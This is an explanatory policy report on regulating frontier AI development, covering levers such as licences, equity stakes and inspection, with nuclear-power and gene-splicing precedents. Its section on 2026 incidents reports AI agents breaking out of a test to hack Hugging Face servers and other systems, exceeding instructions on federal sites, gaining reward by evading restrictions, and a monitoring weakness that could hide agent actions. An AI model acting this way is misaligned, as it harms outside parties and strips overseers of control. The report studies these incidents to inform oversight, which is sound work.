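# Government-regulated development and public/private collaboration in governing advanced AI

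## What regulated development means and why it is proposed for AI

Under government-regulated development, private companies keep building a powerful technology while public rules govern how they build it, train it, use it in-house and release it. This is often combined with public/private collaboration, in which companies build the technology and the state shares in the funding, testing, direction or ownership. Before AI, governments tried versions of both approaches on nuclear reactors, gene splicing, aircraft, computer chips and vaccines. In 2026 both became central to the debate over frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies build.

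Such arrangements lie between a free market and a state monopoly. In a free market, a firm trains whatever model it likes and is afterwards subject to the laws that apply to any business. Lorica (2026) takes a position fairly close to this in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, where his default is to apply existing law to the uses of AI, sector by sector. A state monopoly on AI would probably mean a centralised project, in which a single programme run or led by one or more governments does all or most frontier development.

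### The state's levers

A government that wants something between the poles has about six levers. In rough order of force:

1. Voluntary agreement. Firms make promises that no court will enforce, as the heads of six companies did in the accord on safety audits that they signed with President Trump in September 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).
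2. Contract. The state buys, and attaches conditions to the money. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all took Pentagon contracts in 2025, worth up to $200 million, to develop AI for national security, as Verma, Salha and colleagues, in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, recount.
3. Delegated oversight. The state leaves inspection to private bodies or to the firm's own staff, and supervises them. For AI the private body would be an outside evaluator, independent of the developer, that tests a model or audits the developer's controls.
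4. Equity stake. The public holds shares. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed 50% of companies such as OpenAI, a figure that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told him he could not support, though he liked the general idea, as Cappelletti and Kim (2026), in *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking*, reported.
5. Licence. The state gives a permission without which the activity is illegal.
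6. Ownership. The state builds the technology itself, or nationalises the firms that do.

The order is only rough. A 2% stake without votes gives a government less power over a company than a large contract does, and half the voting shares gives it more than many licences would. Governments can also gain power by combining levers. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that nationalisation usually starts with stakes, subsidies, dependence on public purchases and control over chips, and that by this measure it has already begun. That is a very broad use of the word, but a state that is a firm's big customer, owns a small stake in it and controls its access to chips does have more power over it than any one of those roles suggests.

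### Regulating release and regulating development

A rule on release applies when a company is about to let other people use a model. It usually requires pre-release testing by outsiders. Verma and colleagues, a group of student fellows at Dartmouth, propose a federal agency, modelled on the one that approves medicines, to regulate the deployment of AI "but not the development". A review board of engineers, doctors, lawyers, ethicists and others would examine the riskiest systems. Companies and universities could build any system without approval, because the fellows want to address the concern that regulation would slow innovation and weaken the United States against its rivals. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced around the start of December 2026, would also apply its main control at release, by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

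A rule on development applies earlier, to training, testing and the company's own use of a model. Some such rules already exist. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares recent state laws with the Great American AI Act, a federal draft of June 2026, and finds that they closely match in requiring developers to document how they decide on internal use. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, the draft would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a framework for catastrophic risk, covering "both internal and external deployment decisions", and comply with it.

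The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft of December 2026, would go much further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use. It would also let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre in the Commerce Department, hold a company to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow or on the inputs used to build them. One such input is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which lawmakers often use as a threshold because it is easier to measure than capability.

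The meaning of "development" is unclear in these texts. The June draft contains a pre-emption clause, under which federal law would cancel, for three years, state laws on the development of frontier models. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* includes release conditions among the rules the clause would cancel, so on that reading a state law solely about release would count as a law about development.

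Lorica raises a harder problem of definition. Some proposals would pause recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process that produces better AI systems. Lorica asks whether this includes a coding agent tidying up a training pipeline, or an agent running experiments and picking the best result. He finds it more practical to require tests on a model before a company uses it to build the next one, and asks who would set the pass mark. SAFE would leave much of that decision to CAISI, but the pass mark would still have to be worked out.

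### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, at least one AI model did harm outside the company developing it before the company released it. The case for rules that apply only at release depends on this not happening.

On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed an attack on its systems by an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks on its own with software tools. The company did not know whose agent it was and had gone to law enforcement. Five days later OpenAI said its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The models had been taking a test of their cybersecurity skills. By OpenAI's later account, reported in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers,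 copied four private code repositories, and got into systems belonging to OpenAI itself and to other outside parties. Two models took part, and the one mainly responsible was a research model that existed only inside OpenAI.

OpenAI then paused frontier training and moved resources to safety (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 18 August 2026). Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena, and other states told it to keep its documents. In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during testing before deployment.

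On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that over the summer its agents had overstepped their instructions while searching federal websites, in one case by reposting public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. The agents do not seem to have exposed any non-public information. Hours later the company paused training of its latest models for the second time in three months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), instead links the pause to a research model that had gained limited internet access that month. Training resumed on 1 October. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

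The rules most directly relevant to the July breach are those on containment, which cover how a company secures the place where it trains and tests models, and who must stop a run when something looks wrong. OpenAI's monitoring had raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on duty let the evaluation continue. A release licence would not have covered the research model that led the breach, since nobody was about to release it. Requiring tests before internal use would not have been enough either, because the agents broke out during a test. Training also matters, because OpenAI found cases in which models had earned rewards after getting round their restrictions, which can teach them to do it again.

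In *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (November 2026), the law firm Baker Botts notes that no incident the leading labs have disclosed caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. These incidents are therefore good evidence of where harm can start, but they are rather weak evidence of how large it can get.

### The case for involving the state

The most familiar argument for regulation is that AI development can harm outsiders. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in the test that led to the breach and no share in whatever OpenAI learned from it. When a company can put part of its risk on other people, it tends to take more risk than those people would accept. Lawsuits can correct some of this afterwards, but only if the harm is small enough for somebody to pay for it. The heads of AI companies speak of harms too large for that. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive,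 has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, though this is only his guess.

Regulated development is also proposed as a response to competition. A firm that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, so all of them may move faster than any would choose. Firms can still pause alone, as OpenAI did in September despite the competitive disadvantage, and Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*. But these pauses were short, with OpenAI's lasting about a week, and it is less clear whether a company would hold back for a year while its rivals carried on. Both companies have asked for common rules. On 30 November Amodei called for legislation, and Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared standards.

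A national law could end the race between American companies, but not the one between countries. Trump treats the international race as a reason not to slow down. He said in September that the United States leads China and is not going to be "putting on brakes".

Secrecy is another reason for the state to step in. Only the developer sees what happens inside its systems, and it chooses what to disclose. An OpenAI team noticed agents going online without permission about a month before the June alert, but the company did not publish its report on these missed signals until 26 August. Outsiders have had some access by invitation. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, reviewed OpenAI's internal system in a pilot and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched every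 weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when they published their findings. An inspector with a legal right of entry could check such a claim directly.

The last argument is about legitimacy, or who has the right to decide. In March 2026, answering questions on X about OpenAI's new agreement with the Pentagon, Altman sided with "a democratically elected government" over "unelected private companies" and wrote that he was "terrified" by the thought of AI companies acting as if they outranked the government. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) contrasts his position with that of Anthropic, which appears to see a moral duty to check the government when the government conflicts with the company's mission.

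There is some evidence that voters want a say over AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll from the November midterms in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. The question combined the two, so it is hard to know how many voters were thinking of frontier models and how many of data centres being built nearby.

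### The case against leaving it all to the state

If elected governments should have the last word on the technology, they could also build it themselves. In the same exchange in March, Altman said that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as people across most kinds of work). He added that he did not know, and that "it doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory", as Futurism reported. According to the Financial Express' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman sparks debate*, he instead stressed close partnership between companies and government, which is also the outcome that suits OpenAI best.

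The practical obstacle is expertise, because few people know how to build and test frontier models, and most of them work for the companies. The Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029 and let CAISI pay critical experts more than the normal federal scale allows. But money may not be enough. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, points out that the severe-risk evaluations and outside audits the blueprint calls for rely on methods that do not yet exist. This is an argument against a state monopoly, but it is almost as strong an argument against private auditors, who would need the same methods.

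Governments are also slow. SAFE would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues, who admire the bill, call this delay its biggest problem. By comparison, OpenAI resumed training in October, less than three months after Hugging Face's disclosure in July, and there were two pauses in between.

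Better engineering or faster procedures cannot answer the objection that a government might abuse its power over AI. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon named the company a "supply chain risk", and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. Altman, whose own company signed with the Pentagon hours later, called the government's conduct "an extremely scary precedent". No company could have refused if the state had owned the models outright. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* credits competition with helping to prevent a concentration of power, though a company has reason to favor competition when the alternative is a public takeover.

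The opposite danger is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees rather than the public. Kalash expects public stakes to make capture worse, since a government that owns part of an AI company may be less willing to investigate it. A scheme that brings the state and firms closer together therefore has to guard against undue influence in both directions.

### Six questions

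Arrangements with the same name can share out power quite differently. Two "partnerships" may have little in common beyond the word. Six questions bring out the differences:

- Who owns the technology? The answer may be different for the company, the models and the machines they run on.
- Who decides whether a model goes ahead, and at what stage: training, internal use or release?
- Who checks, and can they come in without an invitation?
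- Who pays for the work and for the inspection? An auditor who lives on the developer's fees has a reason to be lenient.
- Who sits at the table besides firms and officials? These are the non-business stakeholders, people with a recognised role who represent neither side, such as scientists, unions, civil-society groups and ordinary citizens. A seat may carry a vote or only a chance to comment.
- What happens to a firm that refuses? Under a voluntary accord it may lose some goodwill. Under a licence it breaks the law if it carries on.

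## Nuclear power in the United States: from state monopoly to licensed industry

From 1946 the federal government owned all nuclear technology in the United States. Since 1954 private companies have built and run reactors under federal licence, and since 1979 they have also inspected one another. People can therefore cite nuclear power in support of either a state takeover of AI or state licensing of it, depending on which period they mean.

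### The monopoly of 1946

The US Army built the atomic bomb through a wartime programme, the Manhattan Project. After the war, Congress passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which established government control of the "production, ownership, and use of fissionable material", in practice the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. A new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), took over the army's programme. According to *Nuclear Power*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, private persons could own neither the material nor the facilities that made or used it.

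Companies still ran plants for the government as contractors. The AEC also controlled technical information and research results, which fell outside the normal patent system. The President appointed the five commissioners who ran the agency. A joint committee of Congress oversaw them, and a committee of leading scientists gave them nonbinding advice.

### Licences and a limit on liability

By 1954 the reasons for the monopoly had weakened. The Soviet Union had tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953, so American secrecy had much less to protect. Republicans, who by then had the majority on the joint committee, had always favoured private ownership, according to the encyclopedia article *Atomic Energy Acts*. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* allowed private companies to build and own reactors if the AEC gave them a licence. The government continued to own the fuel until 1964. When Congress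 gave up that ownership, it said this did not reduce federal power to regulate the material and the plants, according to a note to the US Code that CustomsMobile reproduces.

A licence removed the legal obstacle, but one bad accident could still ruin a company, and private insurers would cover only a small part of the possible damage. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited companies' liability. Private insurers covered the first $60 million of harm to the public and the government covered the next $500 million, but nobody owed victims anything beyond that total. Reactors under 100 megawatts still have a $560 million limit, of which the government covers up to $500 million, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), today's federal regulator.

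For large reactors, Congress later replaced the government's share with a pool that operators pay into after an accident. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, as of July 2025 each site carried $500 million of private insurance, and the owners of all 95 reactors in the pool would share any damage above that, up to about $158 million per reactor. The Congressional Research Service (2025) explains that these "retrospective premiums" fall equally on every reactor of 100 megawatts or more, whichever one had the accident. If a court finds that claims may exceed this total, the owners owe up to 5% more per reactor.

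Here is how the bill would divide for two imaginary accidents:

| Layer | Who pays | $10 billion of damage | $40 billion of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site insurance | Private insurers | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Retrospective premiums | All 95 reactors equally | $9.5 billion ($100 million each) | $15.0 billion ($158 million each) |
| 5% surcharge | The same reactors | Nothing | $0.75 billion ($7.9 million each) |
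| Above the cap | Nobody, unless Congress acts | Nothing | About $23.7 billion |

In the smaller accident, a company with one reactor a thousand miles away would owe $100 million, the same amount the company at fault would owe for the reactor that failed. In the larger one, Congress would have to decide whether to provide more relief, most of which would probably come from taxpayers. Without it, the injured would bear the remaining $23.7 billion themselves.

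The cap is therefore a subsidy, and it weakens a company's reasons to guard against the worst accidents. The pool has a more useful effect, since it gives every operator a financial reason to care how the others run their plants. AI developers have no comparable arrangement, so no pool required OpenAI's rivals to share the costs of the Hugging Face breach.

### A regulator that was also a promoter

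After 1954, the AEC's job was to start a nuclear industry and keep it safe. EBSCO's reference article on the agency describes its exclusive authority over nuclear development, its regulatory powers, and growing trouble over safety, oversight and the environment. The two parts of the job conflicted, because an agency that measures its success by the number of reactors in service has a reason to be lenient about a design with a safety problem.

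In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC, giving licensing and inspection to the new NRC and research, promotion and weapons to a separate agency, whose work the Department of Energy later took over. The split removed the conflict of interest but did not by itself make reactors safe, and the country's worst commercial reactor accident came five years later.

Private bodies can have the same conflict. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which investigated the 2010 spill, found that the American Petroleum Institute had this conflict because it both wrote the drilling industry's safety standards and was the industry's main lobbyist. One industry representative told the commission that the standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator". The government then copied many of them into its own regulations. In AI, the SAFE AI Act would give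 powers over developers to CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, the department also responsible for promoting American business.

### The operators' own inspectors

In March 1979, part of the core melted at Unit 2 of Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission that investigated the accident called for strict federal standards, but also told the industry to set and police its own. By the end of the year, the operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

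People disagree about why the operators moved so fast. Devanney, a blogger and fierce critic of the NRC, credits Price-Anderson, arguing that the accident made operators realize they were insuring one another. That may be part of the reason, though insurers paid only about $71 million in claims and legal costs over Three Mile Island, well within the $140 million available in the first layer, so the other operators never had to pay. Fear for the industry's future was probably at least as strong a motive. The oil spill commission blames the reaction to the accident for more than three decades without expansion.

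INPO is a non-profit company whose members include every organisation licensed to run or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States, according to its own chapter in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (May 2026). Chief executives of member companies sit on its board, and members' dues provide most of its budget of about $110 million. An advisory council of 10 to 15 outsiders reviews its work. INPO lists educators, scientists, engineers and business executives among them, but not union representatives or people who live near the plants. Those groups have to go to the NRC, where they can petition for action against a plant or contest a licence.

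**Peer inspection.** INPO inspectors visit each plant about every two years. When the oil spill commission studied INPO as a possible model for drilling companies, an inspection team had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks on the plant's data, two weeks on site and up to two more on the report. It also watched the operators handle simulated emergencies. Since 2021 INPO has alternated full reviews with smaller visits, and it gives more attention to plants that are doing badly.

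Between visits, the plants send in performance data every month. Managers at a station with three reactors can use the data to compare them with one another, and head office can use it to compare its plants with the rest of the industry, as an INPO executive explains in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

INPO grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5. At a yearly conference, INPO's president takes the chief executives into a private room and shows them the grade of every site. Anyone whose plant has a 4 must explain it on the spot. A 5 means a shutdown, though by the time of the commission's report no plant had received one since the late 1980s. About 40% of plants had a 1, and at dinner INPO congratulated those plants and named no others. The public does not see the grades. INPO argues that staff would stop talking frankly if the reports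 got out, which is plausible, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking how strict the grading is.

INPO membership is formally voluntary. But the NRC requires each site to carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance for cleaning up after an accident, and only NEIL, the industry's mutual insurer, sells it. NEIL sees INPO's grades and charges well-rated plants less. A company that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had arranged equivalent oversight, and the commission expected that NEIL's board would quickly discuss ending its coverage. No company had ever tried to leave. An operator that refused to cooperate with INPO could therefore lose its insurance, and with it the right to run the plant.

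Inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, check whether a plant complies with the law, while teams from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) judge it against standards that often go further. The NRC uses some of INPO's data, and if INPO learns of a violation that the operator has not reported, it must make sure the NRC finds out.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much this backing matters. Starting in December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious safety problems there, including staff asleep on the job. INPO sent letters and scheduled more visits, but the owner's response did not satisfy it, and the plant shut down only when the NRC ordered it to. When the owner proposed a plan for restarting the plant, a panel of industry figures convened by INPO condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

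Some of INPO's own members challenged it in its first five years, according to slides from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), and senior executives responded by giving it more authority. In a presentation at Stanford University, Ellis, a former INPO president, listed its independence from the board, the members and the regulator among the reasons it works. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has questioned how impartial INPO can be when the industry pays for it. INPO's lack of a lobbying role eases that concern somewhat. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* quotes Ellis, then president, as saying that INPO could not legally act as an advocate for nuclear power.

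Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that of nine start-ups in a federal programme for new reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, one of the other eight, said it was too early to commit. Reactors of under 100 megawatts fall outside the retrospective pool, so a start-up that builds them has less of a financial stake in the safety of other companies' reactors.

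Meanwhile the NRC is planning fewer inspections. Its chair, Ho Nieh, justifies this by citing the industry's strong safety culture and calls INPO's reviews "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". He may be right about the established operators. But if INPO's authority depends partly on the NRC, using INPO's success to justify cutting NRC inspections is risky, especially when new operators may not join INPO.

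### Safety and reliability since 1979

American reactors run far more reliably than they did around 1980, when they produced less than 60% of the electricity they would have produced at full power all year. In the NRC's 2026 report, INPO puts the industry's median capability factor above 93%. This is a slightly different measure, which counts how much of its full output a plant was able to deliver. The oil spill commission also found far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns, and a sixfold fall since the 1980s in the industry's measure of radiation harm. The country has not had another accident on the scale of Three Mile Island.

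However, emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two record-low years. The industry wants to halve the number of serious equipment and operating failures from its 2021 level, but INPO admits that this is proving difficult.

It is much harder to say how much of the improvement is due to INPO. Every operator joined, so there are no similar plants outside INPO for comparison. The NRC also tightened its rules after 1979, operators gained decades of experience, and competition in some states' electricity markets gave owners a stronger reason to keep their plants running. Some uneconomic reactors closed, which can raise the average even if no other plant improves. The closest thing to a direct estimate in Camacho's account is 1998 modelling from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. Those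 are measures of reliability and provide only indirect evidence about the risk of a meltdown.

A plant can also be dangerous even when the industry's average is good. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold back the pressure. Neither INPO's inspectors nor the NRC's had caught it. INPO began special reviews of this kind of corrosion the following year. The record supports the claim that frequent expert inspection, with consequences for bad results, probably made plants better run, but it doesn't show how many accidents INPO prevented.

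### Did licensing make reactors slow and costly?

Critics of licensing can cite strong evidence from construction times and costs. Plants under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident typically took about twice as long to build as earlier ones and cost two to three times as much per unit of capacity, after inflation. In 2009, the most recent large project, two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia, was expected to cost about $14 billion and be finished in 2017. The reactors entered service in 2023 and 2024 and cost more than $30 billion.

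Critics of the regulator argue that it kept changing the requirements while companies were building plants. A new rule on pipes or cables could force a builder to tear out finished work, and every month of delay added interest on billions of dollars of debt. These changes almost certainly explain part of the increase around 1980.

But other things went wrong in the same years. Companies often started building before they had finished the design, and many plants were one-offs, so lessons from one did not carry over to the next. Interest rates were very high and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than the utilities had forecast.

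Vogtle is a useful test of whether licensing drives up costs, because Congress and the NRC had by then reformed the process. The owners got a single licence to build and operate the plant, based on a design that the NRC had already certified, but costs still doubled. The detailed engineering was incomplete, suppliers were out of practice at making nuclear parts, and Westinghouse, the main contractor, went bankrupt in 2017. South Korea also licenses its reactors, and its costs stayed flat or fell for decades while the same companies repeatedly built similar designs. Licensing is therefore a fairly good explanation for rising costs only when the rules are unstable.

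Operating costs, by contrast, come down as plants improve, according to INPO's Place, who says that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, a trade-press account, describes an industry that became safer and more profitable under heavy regulation. Even Devanney, who despises the NRC's inspectors as paper-pushers, admires INPO's because they have run plants themselves. INPO can hire such people because it matches industry salaries.

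For AI, this suggests settling the tests before a company starts an expensive training run. That will be harder than it was for reactors, because a reactor design can stay the same for decades, while AI developers change theirs every few months. A regulator would have to either let its rules go out of date or keep changing them.

### Uranium, models and chips

In May 2026 the economists Taimur Baig, of the Singaporean bank DBS, and Anthony Annett, formerly of the International Monetary Fund, argued for nationalising parts of the AI industry. In DBS's *AI and National Interest with Dr. Anthony Annett*, Baig summarises their grounds as public safety, strategic importance, fairness in distribution and a "common imperative". He also mentions a weaker version, in which the public would hold a large share of the equity.

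The comparison with nuclear power supports the safety argument. As *Who should own AI?* (Khanna, 2026) restates it, states control nuclear technology because it can provide energy or weapons. Advanced AI can also do great good or help someone design a pathogen, so perhaps it deserves the same treatment. *We Don’t Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* (Daalder) cites a similar view from within the industry, an essay in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that the most powerful systems may soon look less like aeroplanes and more like weaponizable nuclear material.

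American history only partly supports the economists' conclusion. The state kept its monopoly on nuclear weapons, but it gave up its monopoly on reactors after eight years and relied on licences instead. It could separate the two because the fuel in an ordinary power reactor is not enriched enough to make a bomb. AI has no such separation, because the same model that helps a programmer fix a security hole may help an attacker find one, and someone who gets hold of the model can try to strip out its safeguards. This makes private ownership of the most capable models more worrying than private ownership of a reactor. It also means that a state that nationalised these models would take over a commercial product along with a potential weapon.

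Khanna replies that uranium is a physical substance, so a government can fence a reactor, guard an enrichment plant and send inspectors to look for missing material. AI is code and know-how, which has already spread through universities, public repositories and freely downloadable Chinese models. He also expects that nationalised labs would be slower and less capable, even if they were safer. He concedes that the nuclear comparison has some force for frontier models, and would have the state "hold the keys" to the few systems capable of a meltdown.

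The argument about spread is weaker for the next frontier model, which at first exists only on its developer's machines, than for models that anyone can already download. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months, in data centres that use as much electricity as a town. A handful of companies, above all TSMC in Taiwan, make the most advanced chips. A government can find these data centres, count the chips and require a licence for any training run above a certain size. Khanna treats chips and data centres as a supply-chain matter, for which export controls and standards for testing and verification are enough. This understates their importance, because a regulator could also use them to control the models he is worried about.

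Still, inspecting a chip reveals much less than inspecting a fuel rod. Highly enriched uranium in the wrong building is suspicious in itself, whereas the same chips can train a dangerous model or forecast the weather. An inspector would have to find out what the chips were computing, which requires access to the developer's records and probably to its staff. Physics also fixes roughly how much uranium a bomb needs, while researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training compute. A legal compute threshold would therefore let through more capable models each year unless someone kept lowering it.

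The parallel almost completely fails once a model is released or stolen. A reactor needs new fuel every year or two, and the supplier can stop sending it. A trained model is a file that anyone who has it can copy for almost nothing, and running a copy takes far fewer chips than training the original did. Controlling hardware is therefore most useful during training and large-scale use inside the company, before a release or theft. The main model in the Hugging Face breach was still at that stage. An inspector with a right of entry could have examined how OpenAI contained it, and a regulator with the NRC's powers could have ordered the run to stop.

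An INPO for AI could supply some of the inspectors that a government would struggle to hire. It would face problems that the oil spill commission foresaw for drilling. Power companies mostly used similar designs and had few secrets to protect from one another, but an AI developer would be showing its most valuable research to engineers from its closest rivals, and their meetings might raise antitrust questions. Nuclear operators could also lose their licences, and their insurer wanted to see their grades, whereas an AI company could leave a peer-inspection scheme today and keep training models.

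## Gene-splicing research in the 1970s: scientists and citizens on the review board

People who live near an American nuclear plant can petition the NRC, but they have no seat at INPO. Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had more say over gene-splicing research. In 1976 the city chose a board of local people to examine the new experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and then wrote most of the board's advice into law.

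In gene splicing, or recombinant DNA research, a scientist cuts a gene out of one organism, joins it to a carrier such as a virus or a small ring of bacterial DNA, and puts the result into a host cell, which copies the new gene whenever it divides. The usual host was *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Some biologists feared that a host carrying a toxin gene, antibiotic resistance or DNA from a tumour virus would escape the laboratory and spread among people. Nobody knew how likely this was, and the experiments that might provide an answer looked dangerous themselves.

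### The scientists' pause

Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, traces the worry about gene splicing to 1971. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to splice DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and he planned to put it into *E. coli*. Another biologist telephoned to object, and Berg postponed that step. In July 1974 a National Academy of Sciences committee chaired by Berg asked scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and splicing in DNA from animal viruses.

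The committee could not compel anyone to stop, but scientists did so until the following February. The pause was probably easier to keep than one in AI would be today, because nobody was yet selling anything made with the technique and many of the researchers depended on the same few public funders.

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, to decide whether and how to resume the paused gene-splicing experiments. Berg settled the guest list, which was almost entirely leading molecular biologists. Sixteen journalists could attend if they published nothing until the meeting ended. A few lawyers spoke, and one suggested that the Secretary of Labor might end up with final authority over the work. Fredrickson thinks such warnings made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves. The organisers drafted a statement overnight,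 and on the last morning only four or five people voted against it.

The central idea of the final version, the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, was that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. It set four levels:

| Estimated risk | Laboratory | Host and carrier |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Lab coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection | No special requirement |
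| Low | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes a fine spray | Existing ones, until safer ones become available |
| Moderate | Gloves, filters, air pressure kept below that outside | Much less able to multiply outside the laboratory |
| High | Airlocks, showers on the way out, treatment of exhaust air and waste | Rigorously tested, with growth confined to the laboratory |

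Random fragments of monkey DNA, for instance, might carry a virus that could infect people. A scientist who wanted to copy them needed a moderate-risk laboratory and a weakened host. Once the scientist knew what a fragment contained, the requirements could loosen. The conference also called for some experiments to be postponed, including any with DNA from highly dangerous germs.

The day after the conference, a new advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, adopted the draft as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. In June 1976, NIH replaced these rules with full guidelines, which were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, according to the Federal Register notice *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. The guidelines graded both laboratories, from P1 to P4, and the weakened bacteria. In a strain of grade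 EK2, no more than about one cell in 100 million was supposed to maintain a spliced gene under conditions like those outside the laboratory.

Anthropic later modelled its AI safety levels loosely on the levels that biologists use for dangerous germs. An AI developer can imitate the airlocks by isolating networks and restricting access, but it has no close equivalent of the weakened bacterium, because a stolen model runs as well on a thief's computers as on the developer's. If the isolation fails, as it did before the Hugging Face breach, fewer safeguards remain.

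### How Cambridge chose and used its board

Harvard planned a P3 laboratory in the middle of a crowded city. It gave public notice of the building work in a local paper's classified advertisements, without mentioning recombinant DNA. Some of Harvard's own biologists objected to the plan, and a Boston weekly put the dispute on its cover. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had been fighting Harvard for years, called hearings. In July 1976 the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 work, according to *Current Opinion*, by Science for the People, the left-wing scientists' group that had helped raise the alarm. The council later extended the ban into 1977.

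Cambridge had no authority over national science policy, but it did have power over public health. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, considers the shift from science policy to public health the city's lasting contribution. A laboratory leak could affect nearby residents as well as laboratory workers, so the residents' representatives could regulate the research.

The city manager, Sullivan, was responsible for choosing the board. In a letter to the council, he explained why he had rejected two designs (Sullivan, 1976). He expected that on a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, the two sides would try to win over the neutral members. He also decided against a board of scientists, because the dispute was among scientists and he doubted he could find knowledgeable ones without fixed views. He therefore approached residents "from different walks of life" himself.

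The nine people he named included a nurse, a structural engineer, a nun who worked for a hospital board, a former mayor and a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases. None had done biological research, according to Cambridge Day. He chose the members himself rather than by lottery, and at least one already had views on science and politics. Scheffler describes that member, Sheldon Krimsky of Tufts University, as aligned with Science for the People.

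The board could hire consultants if Sullivan approved, and could ask for laboratory plans and for reports from the universities' own safety committees. It met for five months and cross-examined experts from both sides. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, and 25 hours of deliberation. The scientists had to show that the work was safe for the city "beyond all reasonable doubt".

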